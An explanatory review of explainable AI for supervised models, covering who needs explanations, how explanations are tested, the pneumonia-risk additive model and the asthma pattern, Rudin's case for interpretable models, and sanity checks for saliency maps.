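# Whom explanations of supervised learning models serve, and how to test whether they do

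## What is explained, to whom, and what counts as a test

A supervised model is a program that developers fit to examples with known answers so that it can predict the answers for new cases. Lenders use such models to estimate who will default, hospitals to estimate which patients are in danger, and welfare agencies to pick claims for investigation. Many of these models are too large for anyone to read. A research field, usually called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), develops methods for showing people what a model does or why it produced a particular result. DARPA, the American defence research agency, used the same name for a programme it launched in 2017.

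Engineers, doctors, fraud analysts, auditors, scientists and applicants whom a bank has turned down all want explanations of supervised learning models, but for different purposes. An explanation that lets an engineer find a fault may be useless to an applicant who wants to know what to do next. Calling an explanation good therefore makes little sense without saying whom it helps, for what purpose, and how anyone tested that.

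### A model that predicts loan defaults

Suppose a bank wants to estimate whether an applicant will repay. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, set out the standard recipe. Each past borrower becomes a list of numbers x. The entries are the features, meaning the inputs to the model: salary, say, and type of employment contract, and number of missed payments. Each past borrower also comes with a known answer y, repaid or defaulted. The developers choose a family H of candidate models, for instance all decision trees up to a certain depth, and a learning algorithm searches that family for the candidate h with the smallest average error:

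h* = arg min over h in H of (1/n) Σ S(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of past borrowers, and S measures error, which grows as the prediction h(xᵢ) gets further from what borrower i did. The chosen candidate h* is the model, and the bank runs it on new applicants. This is classification, because the model predicts one of a few classes. Predicting a quantity, such as the price of an apartment, is called regression.

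Only average error on past cases enters that formula. If the model is right about 95 borrowers in 100, the bank knows how often to expect a mistake, but not which applicants the model will get wrong or why. It also doesn't know whether the model relies on something the bank would be ashamed of, such as a postcode that stands in for ethnicity. The accuracy figure is also less reliable than it looks, because the bank observes repayment only from people it lent to and can't check the model's predictions about those it refused.

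In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, which they distinguish from uncertainty. A bank can quantify its uncertainty about an applicant, but it can't write down everything it means by fair lending, so it can't have the algorithm optimise for fairness. Similarly, developers may tune a medical system to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking the pills. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanation when the problem is well understood and long tested, or when errors do little harm. Postal sorting is one example. Loan decisions do need explaining, though not to everyone. Burkart and Huber remark that a customer whose loan is approved will probably never ask why.

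McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, point out that all the methods below describe how a prediction came about but don't justify it. An explanation may show that missed payments weighed heavily against an applicant. Whether they should have depends on choices made by the people who gathered the data and trained the model, and those people have to answer that question.

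### The families of explanation

Two distinctions organise most of the field. The first is between local explanations, which concern one prediction, and global explanations, which concern the model's behaviour as a whole. The second is between inherently interpretable models, which are simple enough to read, and post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces afterwards. Belle and Papantonis (2021), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, a review partly funded by the British bank NatWest, follow an invented data scientist called Jane through a loan-approval project. Her story is a useful example because she needs another method each time her colleagues at the bank ask something new.

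Jane first tries inherently interpretable models. These include small decision trees, short lists of if-then rules, and linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Such a model is its own global explanation, because anyone who can read it can see how it treats every applicant. Following one applicant's path through a tree also gives a local explanation. The model has to be small, because a tree with thirty levels is hard to follow even though it works the same way as one with three. In the story, the readable models are less accurate than Jane would like, so she settles on a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees. Real projects need not face this trade-off. Burkart and Huber cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who holds that interpretable models often lose no accuracy when the data are structured and the features meaningful.

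A surrogate model is a simple model trained to imitate a complicated one. Burkart and Huber write its training as the same kind of search as before, except that the error measure S now compares the surrogate w(x) with the complicated model's output b(x) instead of with what the borrower did. A global surrogate imitates the model across all applicants and gives a rough picture of its general policy. A local surrogate imitates it only for cases close to one applicant, to show what matters for those cases. LIME is the best-known method of this kind. Jane uses a related method called anchors and obtains the rule that, for applicants like this one, a salary above £20,000 and no missed payments lead to approval.

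Feature attributions are lists of numbers that give how much each feature contributed to one prediction, so they are local. They are for someone who wants to know what counted for or against a particular applicant, and how much. The most popular method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Jane starts with SHAP, but her colleagues soon ask at what salary the refusal would have become an approval, which can't be determined from the attributions. To find out, she has to vary the salary, hold everything else fixed and plot the model's output. Attributions can also mislead when features are strongly correlated, as salary and job title tend to be.

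A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heatmap over its pixels. Some methods compute how sensitive the output is to a small change in each pixel. Another, integrated gradients, adds up these sensitivities along a path from a neutral image to the real one. The map is local, so it shows which parts of one particular image the model responded to. A lender could use one only if it ran a model on images, such as scanned identity papers.

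A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the model to give a different result. It is local, and it fits the applicant's question better than an attribution does. Jane's colleagues come across an application that the bank's experts would have approved but the model rejected. Jane finds that the model would have approved it if the applicant hadn't missed one payment. This is a good counterfactual, but it isn't much help to the applicant, who can't go back and make the payment. In the literature, "recourse" refers only to a change that an affected person (someone the model makes a prediction about) can actually make.

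Explanations by example point to past cases. One kind shows training examples that resemble the applicant, so that a loan officer can see which past cases the model treats as similar. Another kind finds the training examples that most influenced a prediction, by estimating how the model would change if a developer deleted them. Both are usually local, but estimating the effect of deletion can also answer a global question. For example, if Jane's colleagues find junk records in the training data, she can tell them that removing those records would not change the model's performance. With either kind, people must work out for themselves which part of an example matters, and the example may expose somebody else's personal data.

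Concept-based explanations use ideas that no single feature represents. A person collects examples of an idea, such as stripes, and the method measures whether the pattern that stripes produce inside a neural network pushes its output towards "zebra". The result usually covers a whole class of predictions, so it is closer to a global explanation than a local one. A bank could use the same approach to check whether its model had picked up something like unstable income, even if the data had no column with that name.

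At the end of the story, Jane's colleagues are content with the model and the explanations because Belle and Papantonis wrote the story that way. It illustrates well that different questions need different methods, but we can't learn from it whether a real credit committee would have read the charts correctly or made better decisions with them.

### Who is asking

The simplest way to sort user groups (people who want an explanation for the same purpose) is by what they know. Burkart and Huber distinguish non-experts, who receive the decision; domain experts, such as doctors, who know the subject but not machine learning; and two kinds of developer, who know machine learning but little of the subject. They also expect the groups to differ in patience and taste. A doctor may be offended by an overly simple explanation, and someone with moments to read needs a different explanation from someone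 with days.

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, instead sort people into six roles by their relation to the system. In the loan case, the creators are the lender's developers or an outside firm. The operators are the staff who deal with the customer and enter the application. The executors are the senior employees who set the rule that turns a score into a yes or no. The applicant is the decision-subject. Earlier applicants, whose records trained the model, are data-subjects, and the financial regulator or ombudsman is an examiner.

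Each role makes different demands on an explanation, some of them technical. An examiner investigating an old refusal needs the explanation that would have applied on the day of the decision, which is hard to produce if the lender has since retrained the model. A data-subject may want to know how deleting her record would affect the model. Deletion doesn't change a neural network until someone retrains it, but it immediately changes a model that compares each applicant with the nearest past cases. The roles can also conflict. An applicant wants to learn how to get a lower risk score, and the lender worries that applicants who learn this will manipulate their scores.

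Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, begin with what people want, whereas Tomsett and colleagues begin with roles. Langer and colleagues drew 29 of these wants, which they call desiderata, from more than 100 publications and attached each to one or more of five classes of people. Users, such as loan officers, want systems that are usable and want to trust them to the right degree. Developers want to verify that the system works and to improve its performance. Affected parties want fair and ethical treatment. Deployers, the managers who decide to adopt a system, want staff to accept it and want it to comply with the law. Regulators want trustworthiness and somebody to hold accountable. This classification is useful, but it reflects what researchers have written. Langer and colleagues say that most of the publications only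 claim that explanations satisfy these desiderata, and that they themselves relied partly on common sense to match desiderata to classes.

The newest list of stakeholders is in TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability published in September 2025 by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC (2025) lists separately the objectives of AI users, developers, product or service providers, platform providers, system integrators, data providers, evaluators, auditors, subjects, and relevant authorities such as policy makers and regulators. It defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or believe that it affects them. The list divides the supply side much more finely than the five classes of Langer and colleagues do, as one might expect from a document meant to help organisations comply with regulation, but it still has only one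 heading, "AI subject", for people such as a refused loan applicant.

All these schemes allow one person to hold several roles. Tomsett and colleagues give the example of a driver with a route-planning app, who is operator, executor and decision-subject at once. A more basic difficulty is that a role label can be right about a person's purpose but wrong about her background. Consider a loan officer who applies for a mortgage at her own bank. At work she is a user who wants to know how far to rely on a score. When her own application is refused, she becomes an affected person who wants to know whether to contest the decision. She still knows what the score means and which documents affect it, so an explanation written for the typical refused customer would tell her little that is new.

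Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, build their framework around this separation, describing what a person knows and what the person needs independently, so that any combination is possible. Knowledge may be formal (from study), instrumental (from using tools) or personal (from experience), and it may concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. Needs range from two long-term goals (understanding the model and building trust in it), through seven objectives such as debugging a model or contesting a decision, to concrete tasks such as judging whether one prediction is reliable. So a tenants' activist with no technical training may want to debug a lending model, and may be better placed than its developers to notice certain errors. Suresh and colleagues would also call an explanation of a loan refusal incomplete if it described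 skewed training data but left out the history behind the skew, such as redlining, the American practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods.

The framework was applied to 58 papers about interpretability and the people it is for. Debugging or improving a model came up in 21 papers, and justifying an action to someone else also came up in 21. Contesting a decision came up in 7 and learning how one's own data are used in 6, mostly in legal arguments that people ought to be able to do these things, with few methods for doing them. Researchers had paid most attention to the needs of those who build and run models.

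Describing people in more detail still doesn't determine which explanation suits them. In *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021) looked for a rule to translate a person's needs into the technical properties of a method, and found none in the literature. One property may serve several needs, and one need may depend on several seemingly unrelated properties. The researchers offer questionnaires and checklists so that a data scientist can work through each case by hand. If no rule connects needs and methods, finding out whether an explanation suits a group requires testing it with that group.

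### Three levels of testing

In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that evaluation in the field relied largely on "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of testing, which many later writers, including Burkart and Huber, have adopted.

At the most demanding level, real users perform real tasks. For example, loan officers would decide actual applications with and without the explanation, and the experimenter would compare their decisions. A somewhat cheaper version keeps the experts but shortens the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim also require a comparison with explanations that a human colleague would write, since a method that is better than no explanation may still be worse than a colleague's. Tests at this level are slow and expensive, but they measure what people built the system to achieve.

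At the next level down, ordinary people do simplified tasks. The experimenter may show them two explanations and ask which is better. In forward simulation, which is harder, participants receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. How well they do this measures simulatability. In counterfactual simulation, they must say what change to the input would produce a different output. Participants are easy to recruit and the experimenter controls the conditions, so this level suits general questions, such as what kind of explanation people understand best under time pressure.

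The cheapest level of testing involves no people. A program computes a proxy metric, a score that researchers take as a sign that an explanation is good: the number of rules in a list, the depth of a tree, or the number of features used. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such scores most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the quality being measured matters, for example that shorter rule lists are easier to use. They also accept these scores for methods that are not yet mature and where experiments on people would be unethical. Without evidence from such experiments, a researcher who shortens a rule list can only guess whether it has become easier to understand.

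How well an easier test can stand in for a more demanding one depends on what the substitution removes, which the framework of Suresh and colleagues helps identify. If doctors are too busy to take part in a study of a diagnostic model, medical students may be suitable substitutes because they share the formal medical knowledge the task requires. Substitution is riskier for explanations of loan refusals, because participants who have never had to worry about credit lack the personal experience of real applicants, and instructions at the start of the experiment can't supply it. Simplifying the task can also change how people use explanations. Suresh and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and co-authors, who found that artificial tasks make people attend to the explanation deliberately, when in real work they might barely glance at it.

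### Faithful, understood, helpful

The three levels specify who takes part in a test and on what task, but not what the test measures. Experimenters can measure at least three things: whether the explanation matches what the model computes, whether people understand it, and whether it helps them.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the model, and a program can often check it without any people. The usual check for a surrogate is how often it agrees with the model. If a small tree gives the same answer as the bank's random forest for 920 of 1,000 applicants, its agreement is 92 per cent, and for the other 80 it explains a decision the model did not make. Its reasons may also differ from the forest's for some of the 920, because two models can reach the same answer in different ways. For attributions, Burkart and Huber describe a test that changes the features the explanation ranks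 highest and checks whether the prediction moves more than it does when unimportant features change.

Only studies with people can show whether people understand a system. Langer and colleagues treat understanding as a question about mental models, the pictures people have of how a system works. An experimenter can ask participants to draw or describe the system, to predict its output for a given person, or to say what a change in one feature would do. Asking participants whether they understood is a poor substitute because, as Langer and colleagues note, people can be confident that they understand a system when they do not.

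Whether an explanation helps depends on what the person wanted. In Langer and colleagues' account, it can help only through understanding. A method provides information, people come to understand something from it, and that understanding may or may not bring them closer to what they wanted. Langer and colleagues distinguish finding out whether a model meets a goal from making it meet that goal. A regulator may want to know whether a lending model is fair, and a good explanation can provide that knowledge. The regulator may also want the model to be fair, but the explanation doesn't change the model, so someone still has to fix any unfairness.

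An explanation can pass any one of these tests and fail another, so a good result on one can't stand in for a result on the others. A printout of every tree in Jane's random forest would be perfectly faithful, but no one could follow it. A surrogate with four rules may be clear to everyone but wrong about the applicant who is asking. The finding about the missed payment is faithful and anyone can understand it, but it gives the applicant nothing to act on. A study that reports only that participants liked an explanation may not have tested any of the three.

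A clear explanation can even do harm. A loan officer who reads a fluent account of why an applicant is a bad risk may stop looking for reasons to disagree, which can lead to over-reliance, or following a model's advice when it is wrong. A March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC specification covers this danger in an annex with headings on confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion. Over-reliance also makes reported trust hard to interpret. According to Langer and colleagues, people who trust a system too little waste time supervising it, while people who trust it too much accept outputs they should have challenged. If loan officers report more trust after reading explanations, that is good where the model was right and bad where it was wrong, and an experimenter can't tell which without checking the model's advice against what the borrowers later did.

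## Doctors vetting a pneumonia-risk model they can read

In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. A model would estimate each patient's probability of dying, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for those patients, safer. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why and applies a model that doctors can read to the same problem.

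The warning came from another method in the project, which produced if-then rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the pattern to decide who needs a bed would send asthma patients home without the care that had lowered their risk of death.

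The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from a neural network, but they worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For instance, pregnant women might also have received prompt treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the weight and change it. On one of the project's datasets, logistic regression was considerably less accurate, with an AUC of 0.77 compared with 0.86 for the neural network. AUC, the usual measure, is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

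The users here are domain experts who must approve a model before anyone uses it. They need a global explanation because they are approving how the model will assess every future patient. A high AUC can't reassure them, because the patients in the test data received the same kind of care as those in the training data, so a model that counts asthma as protective gets a higher AUC. A more suitable test is whether the experts find a harmful pattern and can correct it.

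### How the curves add up

Caruana and colleagues used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 1,542 of whom died. Each record has 46 features, among them age, asthma, blood tests and X-ray findings. Their model is a generalized additive model with some pairwise terms:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the patient's probability of dying. The left-hand side is the log odds of death, or risk score. β₀ is a baseline that is the same for everyone, and each fⱼ is a curve that converts one feature into points to add or subtract. In logistic regression every curve is a straight line, but in this model a curve can bend, level off or jump.

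*Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) noted that models built only from single-feature curves were significantly less accurate than models that allow interactions, which is why the pneumonia model includes pairwise terms. Age and cancer interact in the pneumonia data. Among patients with cancer, the youngest are at the highest risk, while among the others risk rises with age. No sum of one age curve and one cancer curve can express that pattern. The model uses ten of the 1,035 possible pairs and shows each as a heat map. Together with the single-feature curves, these give a doctor 56 graphs to look at.

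The best-known program for fitting such models is the explainable boosting machine, from Microsoft's software package *InterpretML* (2019). It first divides each continuous feature into bins. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes the next steps. The program grows a small decision tree using only the first feature and adds the result to that feature's curve. It then grows a second tree, using only the second feature, to predict the remaining error, and continues through the other features. After the last feature, it returns to the first and repeats the round many times. Each tree changes its feature's curve only slightly, so the order of the features doesn't matter. Trees split a feature at fixed points, so the finished curves look like staircases. After finishing these curves, the program looks for pairs of features that account for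 the remaining error.

Caruana and colleagues fitted their model in much the same way. They repeated the fitting on 100 random resamples of the patients and drew the spread of the results as error bars. They also shifted each curve so that it averages zero over the training patients. A doctor can then read values above zero as raising risk, and can delete a curve without biasing the predictions from the remaining curves.

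Suppose, for example, that a patient is 82 and has a history of asthma and of chest pain, and that all other terms come to zero. A baseline of −2.20 corresponds to one death in ten patients, and the age curve adds 0.20 at 82. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for the other two curves from a similar model of pneumonia records from 1989. The odds of death were 20 per cent lower with asthma and more than 30 per cent lower with a history of chest pain. Taking the logarithms of 0.8 and 0.7 gives terms of −0.22 for asthma and −0.36 for chest pain.

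| Term | As fitted | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 82 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Asthma | −0.22 | 0 |
| History of chest pain | −0.36 | 0 |
| Risk score | −2.58 | −2.00 |
| Probability of death, 1 / (1 + e^−score) | 7.0% | 11.9% |

The fitted model puts this patient below the average risk. A doctor who suspects that both negative scores reflect prompt treatment can set the two curves to zero, which moves the patient above the average. She could also redraw the asthma curve to add points, but the records contain little evidence of how many, because hospitals treated most patients with asthma intensively.

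The scores are harder to read than they look. Those 0.58 points change this patient's risk by about five percentage points, but would change it by fourteen for a patient whose risk starts at 50 per cent. *Are logistic models really interpretable?*, a user study of models that work in log odds, found that such models gave people limited and misleading explanations.

### What doctors have found in such models

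On the 4,352 test patients, the additive model with pairs reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. Boosted trees also add up many small decision trees, but without restricting each tree to one feature. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so the readable model roughly matched the networks.

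The asthma curve was easy to see, as were two that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, probably for the same reason. Lengerich and colleagues found that these effects appear regardless of the class of model used, which supports the old suspicion that the neural networks had learned them too. The heart-rate curve revealed a fault in the data. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever entered the records coded every normal rate as zero.

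The asthma example shows that harmful patterns can be visible and easy to remove, but it is weaker evidence that doctors would find them. Caruana and colleagues already knew about the asthma pattern when they looked at the graphs, and they didn't test how many harmful patterns doctors unaware of that history would find. They also didn't report accuracy after the repair or try the model on patients.

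Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues later asked doctors true-or-false questions about such curves in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (2020). The doctors got 83 per cent of 360 answers right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and typically felt certain of their reading. They had more trouble with complicated curves, and data scientists have also misread these graphs. A doctor who reads a curve correctly must still judge whether its shape is medically plausible.

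*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes an editing tool called GAM Changer and its use on the pneumonia model. A physician and several researchers removed the asthma effect and smoothed a sudden rise in predicted risk between the ages of 86 and 87. They also raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, which had been about the same as for people 30 years younger. That last edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004. The physician discussed each change, but a machine learning researcher made it, so the session tested a team more than a doctor working alone.

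Being able to edit a model also creates a problem, because people disagree about what to fix. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a loan model that scored applicants with almost no debt slightly worse than those with a little. Most thought the pattern made sense, because people with so little debt may have no experience of borrowing. Two of those who thought so flattened it anyway, one because he didn't want to punish people for having no debt. Another would not change it without asking finance experts.

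Doctors at the University Hospital in Münster came closest to a proper vetting. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, fitted an explainable boosting machine to 15,589 intensive-care stays. Two senior physicians and the developer then reviewed all 85 of its graphs in four hours, using criteria agreed beforehand. They found problems in 33 and removed 18. Five of the removed graphs concerned a blood-clotting test. The team noticed from the histograms that the hospital had changed its measuring procedure in 2019, which nobody had raised before, so these graphs no longer applied.

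The team also removed all five pairwise terms, which ranked as the most important in the model, because nobody could say what they meant clinically. AUC rose from 0.646 to 0.680, about the same as the 0.665 of boosted trees with access to 1,423 features. Vetting the single curves probably contributed little to the rise, since AUC had been 0.681 before the developers added the pairwise terms.

The physicians' comments are less encouraging than the numbers. They found it unnatural to judge one measurement in isolation, and they noticed themselves inventing reasons for odd curve shapes without evidence. They tended to trust the algorithm more when a curve was hard to interpret, which defeats the purpose of vetting. The researchers expected that another team would have removed different curves. Because nobody had planted known errors in the model, we can't tell from the study how many harmful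 patterns the physicians missed.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) extends the preference for readable models to all decisions that can seriously harm people. She argues that developers should build an inherently interpretable model for these decisions instead of adding post hoc explanations to an opaque one.

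Her central reason is that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the model. If it matched the model everywhere, it would be a copy, and nobody would need the original. So it must be wrong somewhere, and its readers can't tell where. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its outputs, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, could produce the same outputs. Her argument seems right about surrogates, which are simple models fitted to another model's outputs. It is weaker against a counterfactual explanation, which can be exactly true of the model even though it covers only one case.

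Rudin also points out that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is. Many judges may not know this, but with a transparent score they could see it and adjust. She adds that COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, over half of all forms will contain an error. On records from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS did.

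Rudin argues that an accurate simple model is likely to exist when many different models predict about equally well on a given dataset. She calls the collection of all such models the Rashomon set. Because data are finite, this set is often large and varied, so it probably includes something simple. She offers this as a plausible argument, not a proof, and concedes that finding the simple model can take heavy computation and much expert time. Finding one is also bad business for firms that sell secret scores. She therefore suggests forbidding opaque models in certain high-stakes uses where an interpretable one performs as well, or at least making organisations report how well the interpretable alternative does. Some public bodies have chosen interpretable models on their own initiative, including Amsterdam, which chose one to look for welfare fraud.

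### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin denies that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, but they could still conflict in some cases. According to the survey *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), they do so when the relationship to be learned is complex and there is enough data to reveal it.

On tabular data (rows of cases with named columns), how well readable models perform depends largely on which models they are compared with. They hold up well against boosted trees. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) ranked models on a collection of regression datasets. The explainable boosting machine ranked above the other interpretable models and XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, but below the best opaque models.

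The stronger competitors are now tabular foundation models, which are pretrained neural networks that can make predictions on a new table without further training. *TabTune* (2025) reports that their accuracy is typically 2 to 4 percentage points higher than that of boosted trees. In June 2025, the public leaderboard *TabArena* (2025) still had other tuned neural networks and boosted trees in its top places. By September 2026, *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026), a health care case study, cited results from the same benchmark in which the foundation model TabPFN-2.5 substantially outperformed tuned trees.

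So the claim that readable models are as accurate as others on tabular data was easier to defend in 2018 than it is now. An average difference of a few points may still be negligible or large at a particular hospital, which supports Rudin's milder proposal that organisations report the accuracy of both kinds of model. A model can also raise its benchmark score by using any pattern that holds in the test data, including patterns like the asthma one that a doctor would remove.

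To make the new models easier to interpret, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, changed the last step so that each prediction is a weighted average of the known answers in the training data. On 55 datasets, this did not reduce accuracy. A doctor could see which past patients contributed to a prediction, but not why the network treated them as similar to the current one.

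Additive models may need to be simpler for experts to check them. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pairwise terms in explainable boosting machines are too irregular for practitioners to check, and restricts each one to a single smooth hill or dip. On six benchmarks, the restricted models were about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs. If that holds more widely, a model that experts can check would be slightly less accurate than one that is called interpretable but is too irregular to check.

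### Correlated features, images and text

Another objection is that the curves, though faithful to the model, may not show what affects patients' risk. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, start with two identical features. Any amount added to one curve can be subtracted from the other without changing any prediction, so the data can't determine either curve. Features that are merely related cause a milder form of this problem. In simulated data where the outcome depended directly on three features, replacing one of them with a related feature that had no direct effect barely changed the average error, from 0.528 to 0.539, but the graphs then attributed the effect to the wrong feature. With real data, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that different fitting programs can produce equally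 accurate additive models that contradict each other.

Deleting the asthma curve may not fully remove the effect of intensive care from the model, because the pneumonia records also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which tend to occur together with asthma. If fitting the model spread the effect over the curves for all three conditions, a doctor who deletes the asthma curve removes only part of it. If the developers drop asthma and refit the model, the other two curves may pick up the part that the asthma curve had captured.

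Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, propose a training penalty on correlated curves and report little loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty and found that the curves could still depend on each other in ways that simple correlation doesn't detect. They would rather show experts several good models than one. Rudin argues that a readable model is likely to exist because many models are equally good, but that abundance also makes it unwise to trust any single one as a description of the world. She says the choice gives experts more flexibility, which may be enough for approving a model, but a doctor who wants to know what kills pneumonia patients needs other evidence.

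This approach doesn't work well for images, because a curve for one pixel would be meaningless. Rudin proposes building the explanation into the network instead. She describes a bird classifier that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat, and adds up the similarities to reach its prediction. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from, but harder to train. The comparisons are part of the computation, although the network still has to learn what counts as similar.

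An additive model can use text only after someone has turned it into features. Wang and colleagues describe a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses the written note of why the child came to hospital, reduced to 83 yes-or-no features for words such as "pain", "fever" and "fall". A physician can check each feature at a glance, but the model uses nothing else from the note.

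## Engineers looking for faults in image classifiers and other models

Doctors could vet the pneumonia model because it gave them a curve for each feature. An image classifier has no such curves, so its engineers usually have to rely on post hoc explanations. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanations, and most of them struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain inputs. The other thirty or so worked at organisations that already used explanations. Engineers and data scientists there used them most by far, mainly to check models before release. The people affected by the predictions rarely saw an explanation.

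Bhatt and colleagues list eight deployments, of which five served engineers and three served loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. In all eight, the organisation compared explanations by a mathematical criterion rather than by whether they helped anyone work better. The sample was not representative, since most of the organisations with deployments belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the field. Interviewees said they kept explanations in-house partly because the explanations often clashed with what domain experts believed, sometimes due to a spurious correlation the model had picked up. This reason probably applies widely. Such a clash would confuse a customer but may be what an engineer is looking for.

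### Gradients, and a path from a black image

Engineers particularly hope to catch shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but have no real connection with the task. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recalls two famous examples, a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph and one that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. As with the asthma pattern, test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because test images usually contain the same tags and snow. An engineer hopes that a saliency map will highlight the tag and reveal the shortcut.

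The simplest saliency map, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) helped to establish, uses gradients. Let S(x) be the score that a network gives to one class, say "horse", for an image x. The map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

For each pixel, this is the rate at which the horse score would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. The engineer usually ignores the sign and draws large values as bright spots.

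Gradients can miss a pixel that matters. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as a pixel's brightness goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. If the pixel has a brightness of 2, a slight change makes no difference and the gradient is zero, even though the score would have been 0 with the pixel black. Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with this by starting from a baseline image x′, often plain black, and turning it gradually into the real one:

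IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 (the black image) to 1 (the real image). The method averages the gradient for pixel i along this path and multiplies the average by the total change in that pixel. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the pixel's total change of 2 gives 1, which is the whole rise in the score.

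The attributions for all pixels sum to S(x) − S(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. SHAP values have a similar property, and completeness was the criterion in three of the eight deployments that Bhatt and colleagues list. But completeness holds for faulty networks as well as sound ones, so an organisation can't use it to determine whether its engineers will find any faults.

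### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers. For Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, they did this in 17 steps from the last layer to the first, redrawing the maps after each step. In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

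Maps from Guided Backprop hardly changed, however much of the network was random. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes the map sharper. Guided GradCAM, which builds on it, did no better. Maps from plain gradients changed a great deal, and so did those from GradCAM, which computes a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer.

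With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies gradients by the pixel values of the photograph. But the ranking of the signed pixel scores lost all correlation with the original almost at once.

A network stores everything it has learned, including shortcuts, in its weights. If a map looks the same with trained weights and with random ones, an engineer can't learn from it what training did. Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces sharp transitions in an image without using any model. An engineer who expects the network to rely on the bird in a photo may therefore mistake an outline of the bird for a good explanation.

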